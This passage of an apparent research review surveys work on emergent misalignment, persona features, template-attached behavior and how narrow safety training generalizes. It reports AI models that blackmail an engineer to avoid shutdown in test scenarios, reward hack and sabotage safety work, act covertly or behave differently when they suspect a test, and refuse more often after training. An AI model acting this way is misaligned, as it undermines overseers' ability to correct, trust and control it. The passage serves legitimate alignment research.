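The difference in loss is the least surprising of these, because a penalty that competes with the training loss will usually leave that loss somewhat higher, whatever the model is learning. The other two measures don't follow from the penalty in the same way, and they suggest why the model needs the penalty. The general rule requires only a push in one direction, like that of a rank-1 adapter, whereas the narrow rule also requires a way to stop the push when the subject changes.

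These measures only partly overlap with minimum description length (MDL). MDL also reflects how quickly a probe learns, which comparing final losses leaves out. Robustness is closer to the variational version of MDL, which counts the bits needed to transmit the weights. A weight between 0 and 1 that can be off by 0.1 in either direction takes about 2.3 bits to specify, while one that can be off by only 0.001 takes about 9. A robust solution therefore takes fewer bits to describe. Influence on pretraining text has no counterpart in MDL. It is more like the starting strength of a feature in the theory of Anguita and colleagues.

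The measures also serve different purposes. Lovering and colleagues used MDL to predict which feature a model would adopt. Soligo and colleagues compared two solutions that training had already found, so their measurements help explain a known outcome.

### Searching for a better-aligned solution

Perhaps ordinary training would find the narrow solution with a different learning-rate schedule. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a chat model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice under several schedules. Some lowered the learning rate smoothly, with or without restarts, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. Such schedules can move training from one solution to another.

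They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had a lower training loss and a better alignment score, and recorded the largest gap in alignment. The gap was small and shrank as they increased the number of test samples, as it would if it came from sampling noise. No schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model at equal or lower loss. Zhang and colleagues say the runs may have reached the same solution or different ones that all cause misalignment. The experiment used only one combination of model and dataset, so it can't rule out a better-aligned solution, but its results are consistent with Soligo and colleagues' conclusion that reaching one requires changing the objective.

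Their other main experiment used activations from before narrow fine-tuning to predict how misaligned the later answers would be. For each test question, they measured how strongly these activations pointed along 150 random directions, then fitted a regression to predict the question's alignment score after fine-tuning from these measurements. On held-out questions, the regression explained 20–50% of the variation in scores.

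The pretrained model's own answers were a weaker predictor. Across 1,414 ordinary user questions, the correlation between its harmlessness scores and those of the misaligned models averaged 0.30, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation. The correlation was statistically significant for three of five fine-tuned models. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, the average was also 0.30, and the correlation was significant for six of seven models.

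Zhang and colleagues point out that the starting model can't determine everything, because fine-tuning it on different datasets produced different patterns of good and bad answers. The activations also reflect what a question is about, and some subjects leave more room for a harmful answer than others. The result is therefore better evidence that the starting representation affects where misalignment appears than that it makes the broad solution easier.

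### Characters learned from pretraining text

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find out what the broad solution consists of. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions, called latents, often correspond to something a person can name. The researchers, at OpenAI, trained theirs on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from the model's pretraining data and a dictionary of 2.1 million latents.

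The researchers compared GPT-4o's activations on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 latents that increased the most. They then added each latent's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations to see whether the model became misaligned, and subtracted it from the activations of the misaligned models to see whether those models recovered. Ten latents had the strongest effect in both tests. To interpret these ten, the researchers collected the passages that activated each one most in public web text similar to pretraining data.

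| Latent | Text that activates it most |
|---|---|
| Toxic persona | speech by morally questionable characters |
| Sarcastic advice | long sarcastic passages of bad advice |
| Sarcasm and satire | sarcastic remarks in reported speech |
| Sarcasm in fiction | sarcastic lines spoken by fictional characters |

The toxic persona latent had the strongest effect. It was also active on jailbreak prompts that ask a model to play a character, and its increase after fine-tuning perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

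Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Bad advice is more likely to come from a reckless or malicious speaker, so strengthening such a character lowers the training loss. The model then shows the character's other habits too. In the terms of the ambiguous-label experiments, the malicious character is a feature that pretraining has already made easy to use, and nothing in the training data limits it to medicine.

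Experiments with reinforcement learning support this account. A model trained on written answers might pick up its misalignment from details of the wording, but a reward gives it only one number per answer. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers about health, law or car maintenance, or insecure code, and found significant misalignment in many of these domains. They conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. In some of its written reasoning, the trained model described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

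Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments on "helpful-only" models, which had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. With supervised fine-tuning, the helpful-only GPT-4o became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. With reinforcement learning, the helpful-only o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version. They suspect the results differ because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, so behavior it rarely produces at the start has little chance to earn a reward.

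Internal changes can appear with a much smaller share of bad training examples than visible misalignment requires. When 5% of the training examples contained insecure code or bad health advice, the toxic persona latent was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was zero. Misalignment became measurable at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

The broad misalignment was also quick to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, brought the rate down to 0.5% in the same number of steps. But the model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so a model can lose most of the general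 misalignment and keep some of the insecure coding. Some other kinds of misbehavior had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

Rao and colleagues give a reason to be careful with this result: in their experiments, a difference in answer length explained most of the fast recovery. They also conclude that there is so far only limited evidence from studies of model internals for stable signatures of emergent misalignment.

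The word "persona" may suggest more unity than the measurements show. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice mostly activated latents for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement, and the resulting models misbehaved in different ways. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found some models that behaved harmfully and also described themselves as misaligned, and others that gave harmful answers but described themselves as aligned AI systems. A single villainous character would explain the first group better than the second.

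Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search with sparse autoencoders in four open models. Fine-tuning strengthened latents related to jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening single latents in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for text connected with these latents, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. This supports the idea that the latents come from pretraining, but it doesn't show that the model would lack them if that text were removed.

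### Is the structure there before fine-tuning?

Wang and colleagues identified their latents by comparing models before and after the bad training. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted a structure from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model that had received no bad training. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The difference in activations therefore reflected only who was supposed to be speaking.

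For each of four unrelated domains, including code and sports, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference. The four subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas random subspaces of that size would overlap by 0.0008. The overlap across domains was even higher, at 0.801, for differences between formal and casual style, so being shared across domains doesn't by itself make a structure special. However, about 82% of the persona structure lay outside the style directions.

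Nadaf then fine-tuned the model while removing the persona component from its activations at every step. If the columns of $V$ are the persona directions, this replaces an activation vector $h$ with

$$h'=h-VV^\top h.$$

The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, and removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the persona component to the untouched model caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned.

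The intervention also eliminated the narrow behavior that the data were supposed to teach, so the model did not use the narrow rule instead when the broad one was unavailable. The narrow rule may be hard to learn, or the model may need these directions to produce any bad advice. It is also unclear where the structure came from, because the model had already gone through both pretraining and instruction tuning.

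A further test compared two explanations for why the behavior spreads. Bad examples may act as evidence about the kind of speaker the model should imitate, or training on one subject may happen to move weights that also affect other subjects. Nadaf divided a fixed amount of bad data among four domains, which produced more broad misalignment than mechanically merging separate weight changes or using a matched harmless mixture. This result favors the first explanation. The ambiguous-label experiments suggest a reason, which is that examples from several subjects contradict any rule about a single subject.

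The results from the first training step are less clear. Nadaf measured how much the first update increased the probability of misaligned answers, relative to aligned ones, on unrelated questions. In 69% of 75 question groups, insecure code had a larger effect than identical code presented as teaching material. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared, and the update from harmless chat pointed slightly more toward misaligned answers than the update from insecure code did. After full fine-tuning, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time and the teaching-code models 4.5–8.0%, which reverses the order Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

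Nadaf also measured how sharply the model's behavior changes along the persona directions. The total curvature along these directions was about seven times that along random ones. Nadaf found no flat direction, where the weights can move without much effect, although a solution that is robust to perturbation might be expected to lie along one. This doesn't contradict Soligo and colleagues, who compared the general solution with the narrow one instead of with random directions. High curvature fits their finding that the general direction is influential, because it means that a small movement has a large effect on behavior.

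Other work finds shared parts in separately fine-tuned models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, in three versions of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights. The five heads most associated with misalignment in each version included three that were common to all. Restoring the original output of the five heads reduced misalignment without making the answers less coherent:

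| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers before | After restoring five heads |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% |

All three versions started from the same model, which could be why they share the heads, as the pretraining account would predict. The result doesn't show whether differently pretrained models would share them. *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, a draft posted on the forum LessWrong, compared six misaligned models from several research groups and found several independent directions instead of one common core. Two groups of directions from models with medical misalignment were nearly perpendicular. The convergence on one direction may therefore depend on the models and the training procedure.

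The fine-tuning method can also matter. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), training a Qwen2.5 model with low-rank adapters moved its activations toward a misalignment persona, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it. With adapters, insecure code strengthened the persona by 8.6 units and secure code by only 0.2. This difference counts against the view that fine-tuning merely wears away the safety training and exposes an earlier, less aligned model, because we would then expect secure code to have some of the same effect. But the opposite movement under full fine-tuning is hard to reconcile with any account in which the pretrained weights alone determine the outcome. Malladi and colleagues proved that adapters and full fine-tuning should behave alike when the kernel description holds, so it probably doesn't hold here. Zhang and colleagues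 and Nadaf used only adapters, so their results may not hold for full fine-tuning.

### Behavior attached to the chat format

Zhao and colleagues propose the Piggyback Hypothesis, in which the bad behavior spreads through the text that surrounds every question. Chat software wraps each question in a template, with a prefix before it (usually a default instruction and a marker that opens the user's turn) and a postfix after it. The prefix is the same in training and in use, and its words have nothing to do with finance or medicine. The hypothesis is that fine-tuning attaches the bad behavior to these shared words, so the behavior also appears on every other question.

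To test this, Zhao and colleagues trained models on wrong financial advice and replaced ten random words or word pieces in different parts of the prompt with similar ones. They scored the models' answers to general questions for alignment on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | No change | Prefix changed | Question changed | Postfix changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 39.7 | 73.2 | 36.7 | 44.2 |
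| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 40.8 | 65.5 | 40.0 | 49.5 |

Small changes to the prefix, such as different capitalization or another date, could restore a normal answer. In one example, the misaligned Llama model recommended cryptocurrency to a bored user, but after slight changes to the prefix it recommended online games.

As a language model reads, it stores two lists of numbers for each word, called keys and values, which later words draw on. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept the words the same but replaced the prefix's keys and values with those from the model before fine-tuning. The alignment score on general questions rose from 40.8 to 90.4 for Llama and from 39.7 to 86.5 for Qwen2.5. The model reads from left to right, so the prefix's keys and values can't depend on the question that follows, and any change fine-tuning makes to them will affect all questions alike.

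This is another case of two features that always occur together in training. "The question is about finance" and "a chat has begun" both predict a bad answer perfectly, and the prefix is easier to detect because it never changes. The hypothesis therefore explains the trigger with a form of the extractability account. It competes with the persona account only if the persona is meant to explain why the behavior appears on unrelated questions. The prefix explains why a behavior spreads to those questions, but not why the model becomes unethical in general instead of recommending stocks whatever the question. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the bias stored in the prefix may correspond to a persona.

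The prefix can carry the misalignment but isn't necessary for it. When the researchers removed the prefix during training, misalignment still appeared, and the postfix seemed to take over its role. In Qwen3, which has only a minimal default prefix, restoring the prefix did nothing, while restoring the postfix brought back much of the alignment. Zhao and colleagues speculate that Qwen3's developers trained it with varied instructions in the prefix, which would have made the prefix less reliable as a shortcut. If they are right, training before the narrow fine-tuning partly determines whether misalignment depends more on the prefix or the postfix.

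Their remedy, token-regularized fine-tuning, adds a penalty for changing the keys $k$ and values $v$ of the prefix from their original values $k_0$ and $v_0$:

$$\text{loss}=\text{fine-tuning loss}+\lambda\cdot\text{average}\left[\frac{\|k-k_0\|^2}{\|k_0\|^2}+\frac{\|v-v_0\|^2}{\|v_0\|^2}\right].$$

The average runs over the prefix and all layers, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows results for Llama after training on wrong legal advice. A method that produces the narrow rule should score high on general questions and low on legal questions.

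| Method | Alignment on general questions | Alignment on legal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.5 | 13.3 |
| Mixing in good answers from other domains | 64.1 | 15.3 |
| KL penalty on good answers from other domains | 68.8 | 20.3 |
| Penalty on changes to the prefix | 85.6 | 27.7 |
| Penalty on changes to the question's words | 91.0 | 79.0 |

Protecting the question's words kept the model from learning the bad legal advice at all, while protecting the prefix still let it learn that advice from the content of the questions. So the narrow rule is not always hard to learn. Much of the difficulty in this model arose because learning through the prefix was easier, and blocking that helped more than showing the model what to do in other cases.

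The same thing happens with harmless behavior. Llama models that had learned to refuse financial questions also refused 91% of unrelated ones, and the penalty lowered this to 47%. A model trained to answer factual questions with a single name or phrase gave replies averaging 17 words on general questions, and restoring the original prefix brought the average back to 253. Neither case involves a malicious character, so a persona can't be the only way narrow training spreads.

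### Overfitting to a uniform dataset

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds a similar bias without asking the models questions. The study ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through models before and after narrow fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations on the first five words or word pieces. The text was unrelated to the fine-tuning subject, but the average difference still reflected it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the difference translated into words such as "stocks", "investments" and "options". When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with "High-growth stocks help you earn big."

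They covered 33 fine-tuned models, six of which had emergent misalignment. They used a language model as an investigator, and it identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well when it could see these differences as when it could only chat with the models.

The study traces the bias to overfitting. The examples in a narrow dataset all have something in common, so a constant shift in the activations lowers the loss on all of them. When the researchers removed the shift, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the dataset mostly eliminated the shift, though in some cases the models learned the intended behavior less well.

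Taken alone, this explanation competes most directly with the pretraining account, since it attributes the spread to a dataset that is too uniform. It explains well why a model brings its training subject into unrelated conversations. It explains less well why a model trained on code gives answers about enslaving humans, which don't resemble the training data. A constant shift moves the activations, but the pretrained layers determine what the model produces from them. Mixing in other text works much as disambiguating examples do, because the shift then raises the training loss on inputs where it doesn't belong.

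The finding also affects how to interpret the other measurements. Researchers often use these narrowly trained models as stand-ins for models with flaws from ordinary training. According to the study, the stand-ins may be unrealistic, because a dataset with a single subject leaves an unusually strong and simple trace. A direction that stands out in such a model might be much harder to find in one that acquired similar behavior from varied data.

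### Geometric limits on local changes

One geometric explanation is that features overlap. Networks can represent more features than they have activations to store them in, which researchers call superposition, so the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular. Suppose the directions for "bad medical advice" and "harm in general" each have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.3. Fine-tuning that moves activations 10 units along the first direction also moves them 3 units along the second, even if no training example targets harm in general. According to Zhang and colleagues, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between fine-tuning data and a harmful direction, and confirmed that a shared geometric space pushes the model's output in the harmful direction.

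The superposition explanation does not require the model to adopt a character, so it competes with the persona explanation of Wang and colleagues. It is still a version of the pretraining account, because pretraining largely determines which features lie close together. Nadaf's experiment with divided data gives some evidence that simple accumulation is not the full explanation, since the merged weight changes produced less misalignment than training on all four domains together.

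In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues work out a more general limit. They define spillover as half the average squared change in a model's output on inputs that fine-tuning was not supposed to affect. The simplest case is a model that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results. Suppose fine-tuning must raise the output for the input (3, 4) by 1. Gradient descent makes the smallest weight change that does this, adding 0.12 to the first weight and 0.16 to the second. The output for (4, 3) then rises by 0.96, the output for (8, 6) by 1.92, and the output for (4, −3) not at all. The same weight change affects the output by different amounts depending on the input.

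Their theorem extends this to nonlinear models that stay close to their pretrained weights during fine-tuning. Up to a constant factor,

$$\text{spillover}\ \geq\ \left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r_0\|}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2.$$

Here $\|r_0\|$ is the total change that the training examples require, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the maximum sensitivity of their outputs to the weights. The tangent-space overlap $\gamma$ measures how strongly the other inputs respond to the weight directions that the training examples use. If the overlap is above zero, some spillover is unavoidable, even when fine-tuning barely moves the weights.

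Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on small networks with inputs of 80 numbers. They pretrained each network on a mixture of two populations, fine-tuned it on as few as 32 relabeled samples from one, and measured how much its output changed on the other. Spillover rose with the overlap. Even when a penalty kept the weights closer to their pretrained values, large overlap still produced large spillover. In another test, spillover grew as the second population moved farther from the first, which Awasthi and colleagues take as evidence against explanations based on distance. At least for the linear model, this growth follows from the set-up, because they moved the population away by increasing its variance, and larger inputs produce larger changes in output, as with the input (8, 6).

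The theorem fits the pretraining account because the overlap depends on the model's gradients at its pretrained weights, the same quantities that define the neural tangent kernel. It gives a minimum size for the side effects but doesn't determine what they are. Training on secure code would also have side effects, and in the experiments of Betley and colleagues they were harmless. The theorem also doesn't rule out the narrow solution of Soligo and colleagues, since their KL penalty changes the objective that the theorem assumes.

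The bound depends on the training direction to which the other inputs respond least, so it weakens as the dataset grows. This is a limitation because emergent misalignment experiments use thousands of long answers. Awasthi and colleagues say that confirming the explanation in real language models will take a more detailed study. The nearest measurement so far comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared activations instead of gradients. At the last token of each prompt, test questions whose activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts also had activations that shifted in a more similar direction during fine-tuning.

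## How far narrow safety training carries: evidence from safety-trained models

Studies of emergent misalignment train a well-behaved model on bad examples from one subject. In safety training, developers instead give a model examples of good behavior, such as refusals of harmful requests, and rely on it to behave well in situations the examples don't include. Whether they can rely on this depends on whether good behavior generalizes as readily as bad behavior.

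### What the pretraining account predicts

Suppose the safety examples are all ordinary chats in which a user asks for something harmful and the model refuses. At least two rules produce those refusals:

| Situation | "Refuse harmful-sounding chat requests" | "Avoid causing harm" | In the training set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for something harmful in a chat | refuses | refuses | yes |
| The model gets a chance to do harm while carrying out a task with software tools | takes it | declines it | no |

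If pretraining made a general disposition to avoid harm easy to extract, training on a modest number of refusals could strengthen it everywhere, much as training on a few thousand bad medical answers strengthens a reckless character. But a model can also separate the harmful examples from the harmless ones by the subject and wording of the request, and all the examples share the same chat format. A model that relies on these cues fits the data, but its good behavior should not extend to situations that lack them.

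Good examples also push a model less than bad ones do. For a choice between two answers, the usual loss pushes the model toward the training answer in proportion to one minus the probability it already gives that answer. If a chat model gives a sensible answer probability 0.95 and a reckless one 0.05, the initial push is 0.05 when training on the sensible answer and 0.95 when training on the reckless one. Safety examples should therefore teach the most where the model currently gets them wrong.

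These predictions are loose because no study appears to have measured how extractable a general disposition to avoid harm is relative to the cues that compete with it. The account is therefore easier to use for explaining known results than for predicting new ones.

### Refusals and the first words of an answer

Older work on refusals found that safety training taught models a very simple rule that mainly affects the start of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with their base models. Their probabilities differed clearly for the first few tokens (words or word pieces) of an answer and were much more similar for later tokens. The chat version of Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests.

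Pretraining helps explain why such a small change was enough. Text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, and Qi and colleagues argue that base models learn this pattern in pretraining. Safety training can then lower the error by making a few opening words more likely. The model had little reason to learn more, because its training rarely included disambiguating examples, in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. People rarely write such examples, and in reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so the reward can't teach it to recover from one. Adding examples of late refusals extended the effect of training deeper into the answer and often made the models more robust.

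Qi and colleagues also connect this shallowness to a finding from 2023, that even harmless later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

More recent work suggests that shallow refusal results from the usual training procedure and is not a fixed limit. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares direct preference optimization, a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, with a staged version. In three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text about three times as much in total. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, suppression averaged 9.0 with the staged version and 3.3 with the standard one.

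A model can also represent harm without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at different points in an answer and found that the model's activations there separated harmful from harmless text more and more clearly as the answer went on. Activations at the answer's own words gave a much weaker signal. BERT likewise had a gap between representing semantic roles and using them. The location of the signal also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning attaches behavior to the template around a chat.

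### From chat to agentic tasks

The case in the second row of the table above, where the model acts through tools instead of answering a request, has become more important as developers deploy models as agents. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) taught a pretrained model about reward hacks, which are ways to get a high score without doing the task. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training program that allowed such hacks. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work.

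The model then received ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterward, it behaved well on chat-like tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked.

The result matches the prediction that good behavior does not extend beyond the chat format, but format may not be the only reason. The model had learned its bad behavior in coding tasks, and the agentic tests were closer to those tasks than chats were. Chat training would have had to generalize to a different format and also undo behavior that had been rewarded in a similar setting.

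*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in models that Anthropic released. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. At the time, the great majority of their safety training was standard chat data without tool use. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether the behavioral training had accidentally rewarded such behavior or the rest of the training had generalized badly, but they now think the main cause was the gap in the safety data.

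In one experiment, they took simple chat environments for reinforcement learning, most of which contained a harmful request or an attempt to get around the model's refusals, and added tool descriptions and more varied instructions. The users' messages stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for the request. When training included these environments, the model improved faster, by a small but significant margin, on honeypots, which are tests that tempt it to misbehave. A mismatch in format thus accounts for part of the gap, since the additions broke the link between good behavior and a plain chat without teaching anything about blackmail.

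### Training against covert action

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to train a disposition directly. Their study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Scheming means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing cooperative. Because scheming is hard to observe, they measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose.

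Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason through a written specification before it acts. Researchers used it to train two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with a specification that ruled out covert action and deception. They tested the models in more than 180 environments, grouped into 26 evaluations that differed from the training data.

| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
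|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

A thirtyfold reduction in covert action on unfamiliar tests is strong evidence that the training generalized. It is less clear what the models learned, because they often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Schoen and colleagues found causal evidence that this awareness lowers the rate of covert action, and they are uncertain how much of the improvement reflects better alignment.

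Test awareness creates another case where two rules fit the same examples. "Never act covertly" and "never act covertly when this looks like a test" lead to the same behavior in any training environment that looks artificial. Unfamiliar tests can't separate the two rules if they also look like tests. Examples that tell them apart would have to be situations that the model takes to be real, and these are hard to build.

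### Examples alone and examples with reasons

A developer can also try to settle the ambiguity by stating the rule. In preference data, a person picks the better of two answers. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that several unrelated or even conflicting reasons can lead to the same choice, so the choice alone doesn't identify the principle behind it.

Kutasov and colleagues compared the two kinds of data on Claude Sonnet 4. They first generated scenarios similar to their honeypot tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. For a second dataset, they gave the assistant an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about ethics and established rules, and removed it before training. The assistant again behaved well, but it was more likely to explain its values. In a third dataset, which contained no honeypots, users described their own ethical dilemmas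 and the assistant advised them. The model then rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should behave.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behavior on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Honeypots, good behavior | about 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, good behavior with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
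| The same, more of it | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice without the final rewriting | about 3 million | 19% |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on the largest honeypot dataset, with about one twenty-eighth of the tokens, although its situations were much less like the test. It also led to better results on a broad automated audit of the model's behavior. Training directly on honeypots had less effect in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

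Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. In the terms of the ambiguous-label experiments, a written reason makes the narrow rule fit worse, because "decline in scenarios like this one" doesn't predict a paragraph about honesty or other people's privacy. But the datasets differed in more than whether they included reasons. The first consisted of ordinary responses that the model already tended to give, so training on them should have changed the model only a little, whereas the extra instruction and the rewriting made the text less like what the model usually writes. Dataset size is a less likely explanation, since a subset of the comparisons gave similar results when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts.

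In a smaller experiment that isolates the reason better, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*) fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on math solutions that put the final answer in a box. They then asked it about other topics, such as gifts or historical facts, and counted how often it boxed the answer.

| Training data | Boxed answers outside math |
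|---|---|
| Boxed solutions only | 10.3% |
| The same, each opening with "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| The same, with no training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |
| Boxed solutions, each opening with a neutral sentence about a set of problems | 62.5% |

Given only examples, the model treated the box as part of mathematics, which is where boxed answers mostly appear in ordinary text. Subject matter was the easier cue to learn, and pretraining had probably strengthened it. One sentence stating the policy made the behavior nearly universal, even though the third version never trained on the box.

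The neutral sentence complicates this because it produced much of the transfer without mentioning boxes. Other filler sentences produced between 21.5% and 62.5% transfer. de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation. The model may have learned to open every answer with the sentence and then learned that a box follows it, but they did not test this. The sentence would then be a constant cue that carries a behavior across subjects, like the chat prefix in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Part of a stated reason's effect might be equally superficial, though only the real reason brought transfer above 90%.

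The comparison was repeated with richer behavior. In one task, the model gave advice that took animal suffering into account. A stripped version of the training data kept the practical recommendation but replaced the ethical reasons with ordinary ones. Models trained with the ethical reasons expressed more concern for animals on new questions than models trained on the stripped version. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score measured expressed concern, which the stripped examples lacked. The result doesn't show that the models would make different choices.

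### Good behavior from a single subject

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, from OpenAI, reports the closest mirror image of emergent misalignment. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues built conversations in which a model is rewarded for fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible risks. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that received the same amount of ordinary training. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other teams had built independently or that tested different behavior, by 9.1 percentage points on average. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

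In a narrower version, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and 14 of these gains were significant.

| Evaluation (higher is better) | Ordinary training | With 5% health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in its written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
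| Questions about its goals and preferences | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 (not significant) |

The effects of training on bad health advice spread to unrelated subjects, and the effects of training on well-judged health advice seem to as well. The gain is smallest where the ordinary model already scored high, as we would expect if the training signal is stronger when the model is wrong more often. Jagadeesh and colleagues also designed the conversations to be difficult, with conflicting interests or uncertain facts. The ordinary model scored only 0.406 on a held-out set of them, so the reward had a lot to correct. The honeypot transcripts that barely helped Claude Sonnet 4 were much closer to what that model already wrote.

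The training data covered a narrow subject, but the behavior they demonstrated applies broadly, since being honest about a medical study requires much the same thing as being honest about a test result in code. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may share such features with the training data, and they treat this as part of their hypothesis.

Rewarding general helpfulness in the same multi-subject conversations did not significantly improve any of the ten evaluations examined, so the subject matter alone did not cause the gains. The trained model also refused more often (in 23.9% of alignment tests compared with 13.2%, and in 2.7% of everyday chats compared with 1.5%), but among answers where neither model refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

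Here too, the model may have recognized that it was being tested. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used prompts from real use of OpenAI's products, which are less likely to look like tests. The model improved on 14 of these, by 3.6 points on average. That implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The two sets measure different things, so test awareness may not explain the whole gap, but the gap suggests that the improvement in ordinary use would be smaller than the headline figure.

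The good behavior also persisted to some extent through harmful training. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, a model that had not yet received any reinforcement learning lost 0.46 points on questions about its goals, while the model with the beneficial training lost 0.07. Their scores on a health benchmark fell almost equally, by 0.35 and 0.31. The model with the beneficial training therefore learned the narrow bad behavior but much less of the broad bad behavior. Because the other model had received no reinforcement learning, the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than the beneficial training specifically.

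### How much of this comes from pretraining

These experiments measure generalization, but most don't vary the pretraining, so we can only infer its role. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that training strengthens a beneficial persona that pretraining made available, but they infer this from behavior and did not look for such a persona inside the model. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment tests had an average rank correlation of only 0.107, which is above chance but low enough that the models could have many separate habits.

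Kutasov and colleagues propose that a model without relevant safety examples falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of an AI, partly from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a test scenario when the AI was given a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of the safety training was tied to the name. To change these expectations, they trained a base model on synthetic documents written like pretraining text, including discussions of Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and then gave it general chat training. Although the stories were not about blackmail, a large, well-constructed set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

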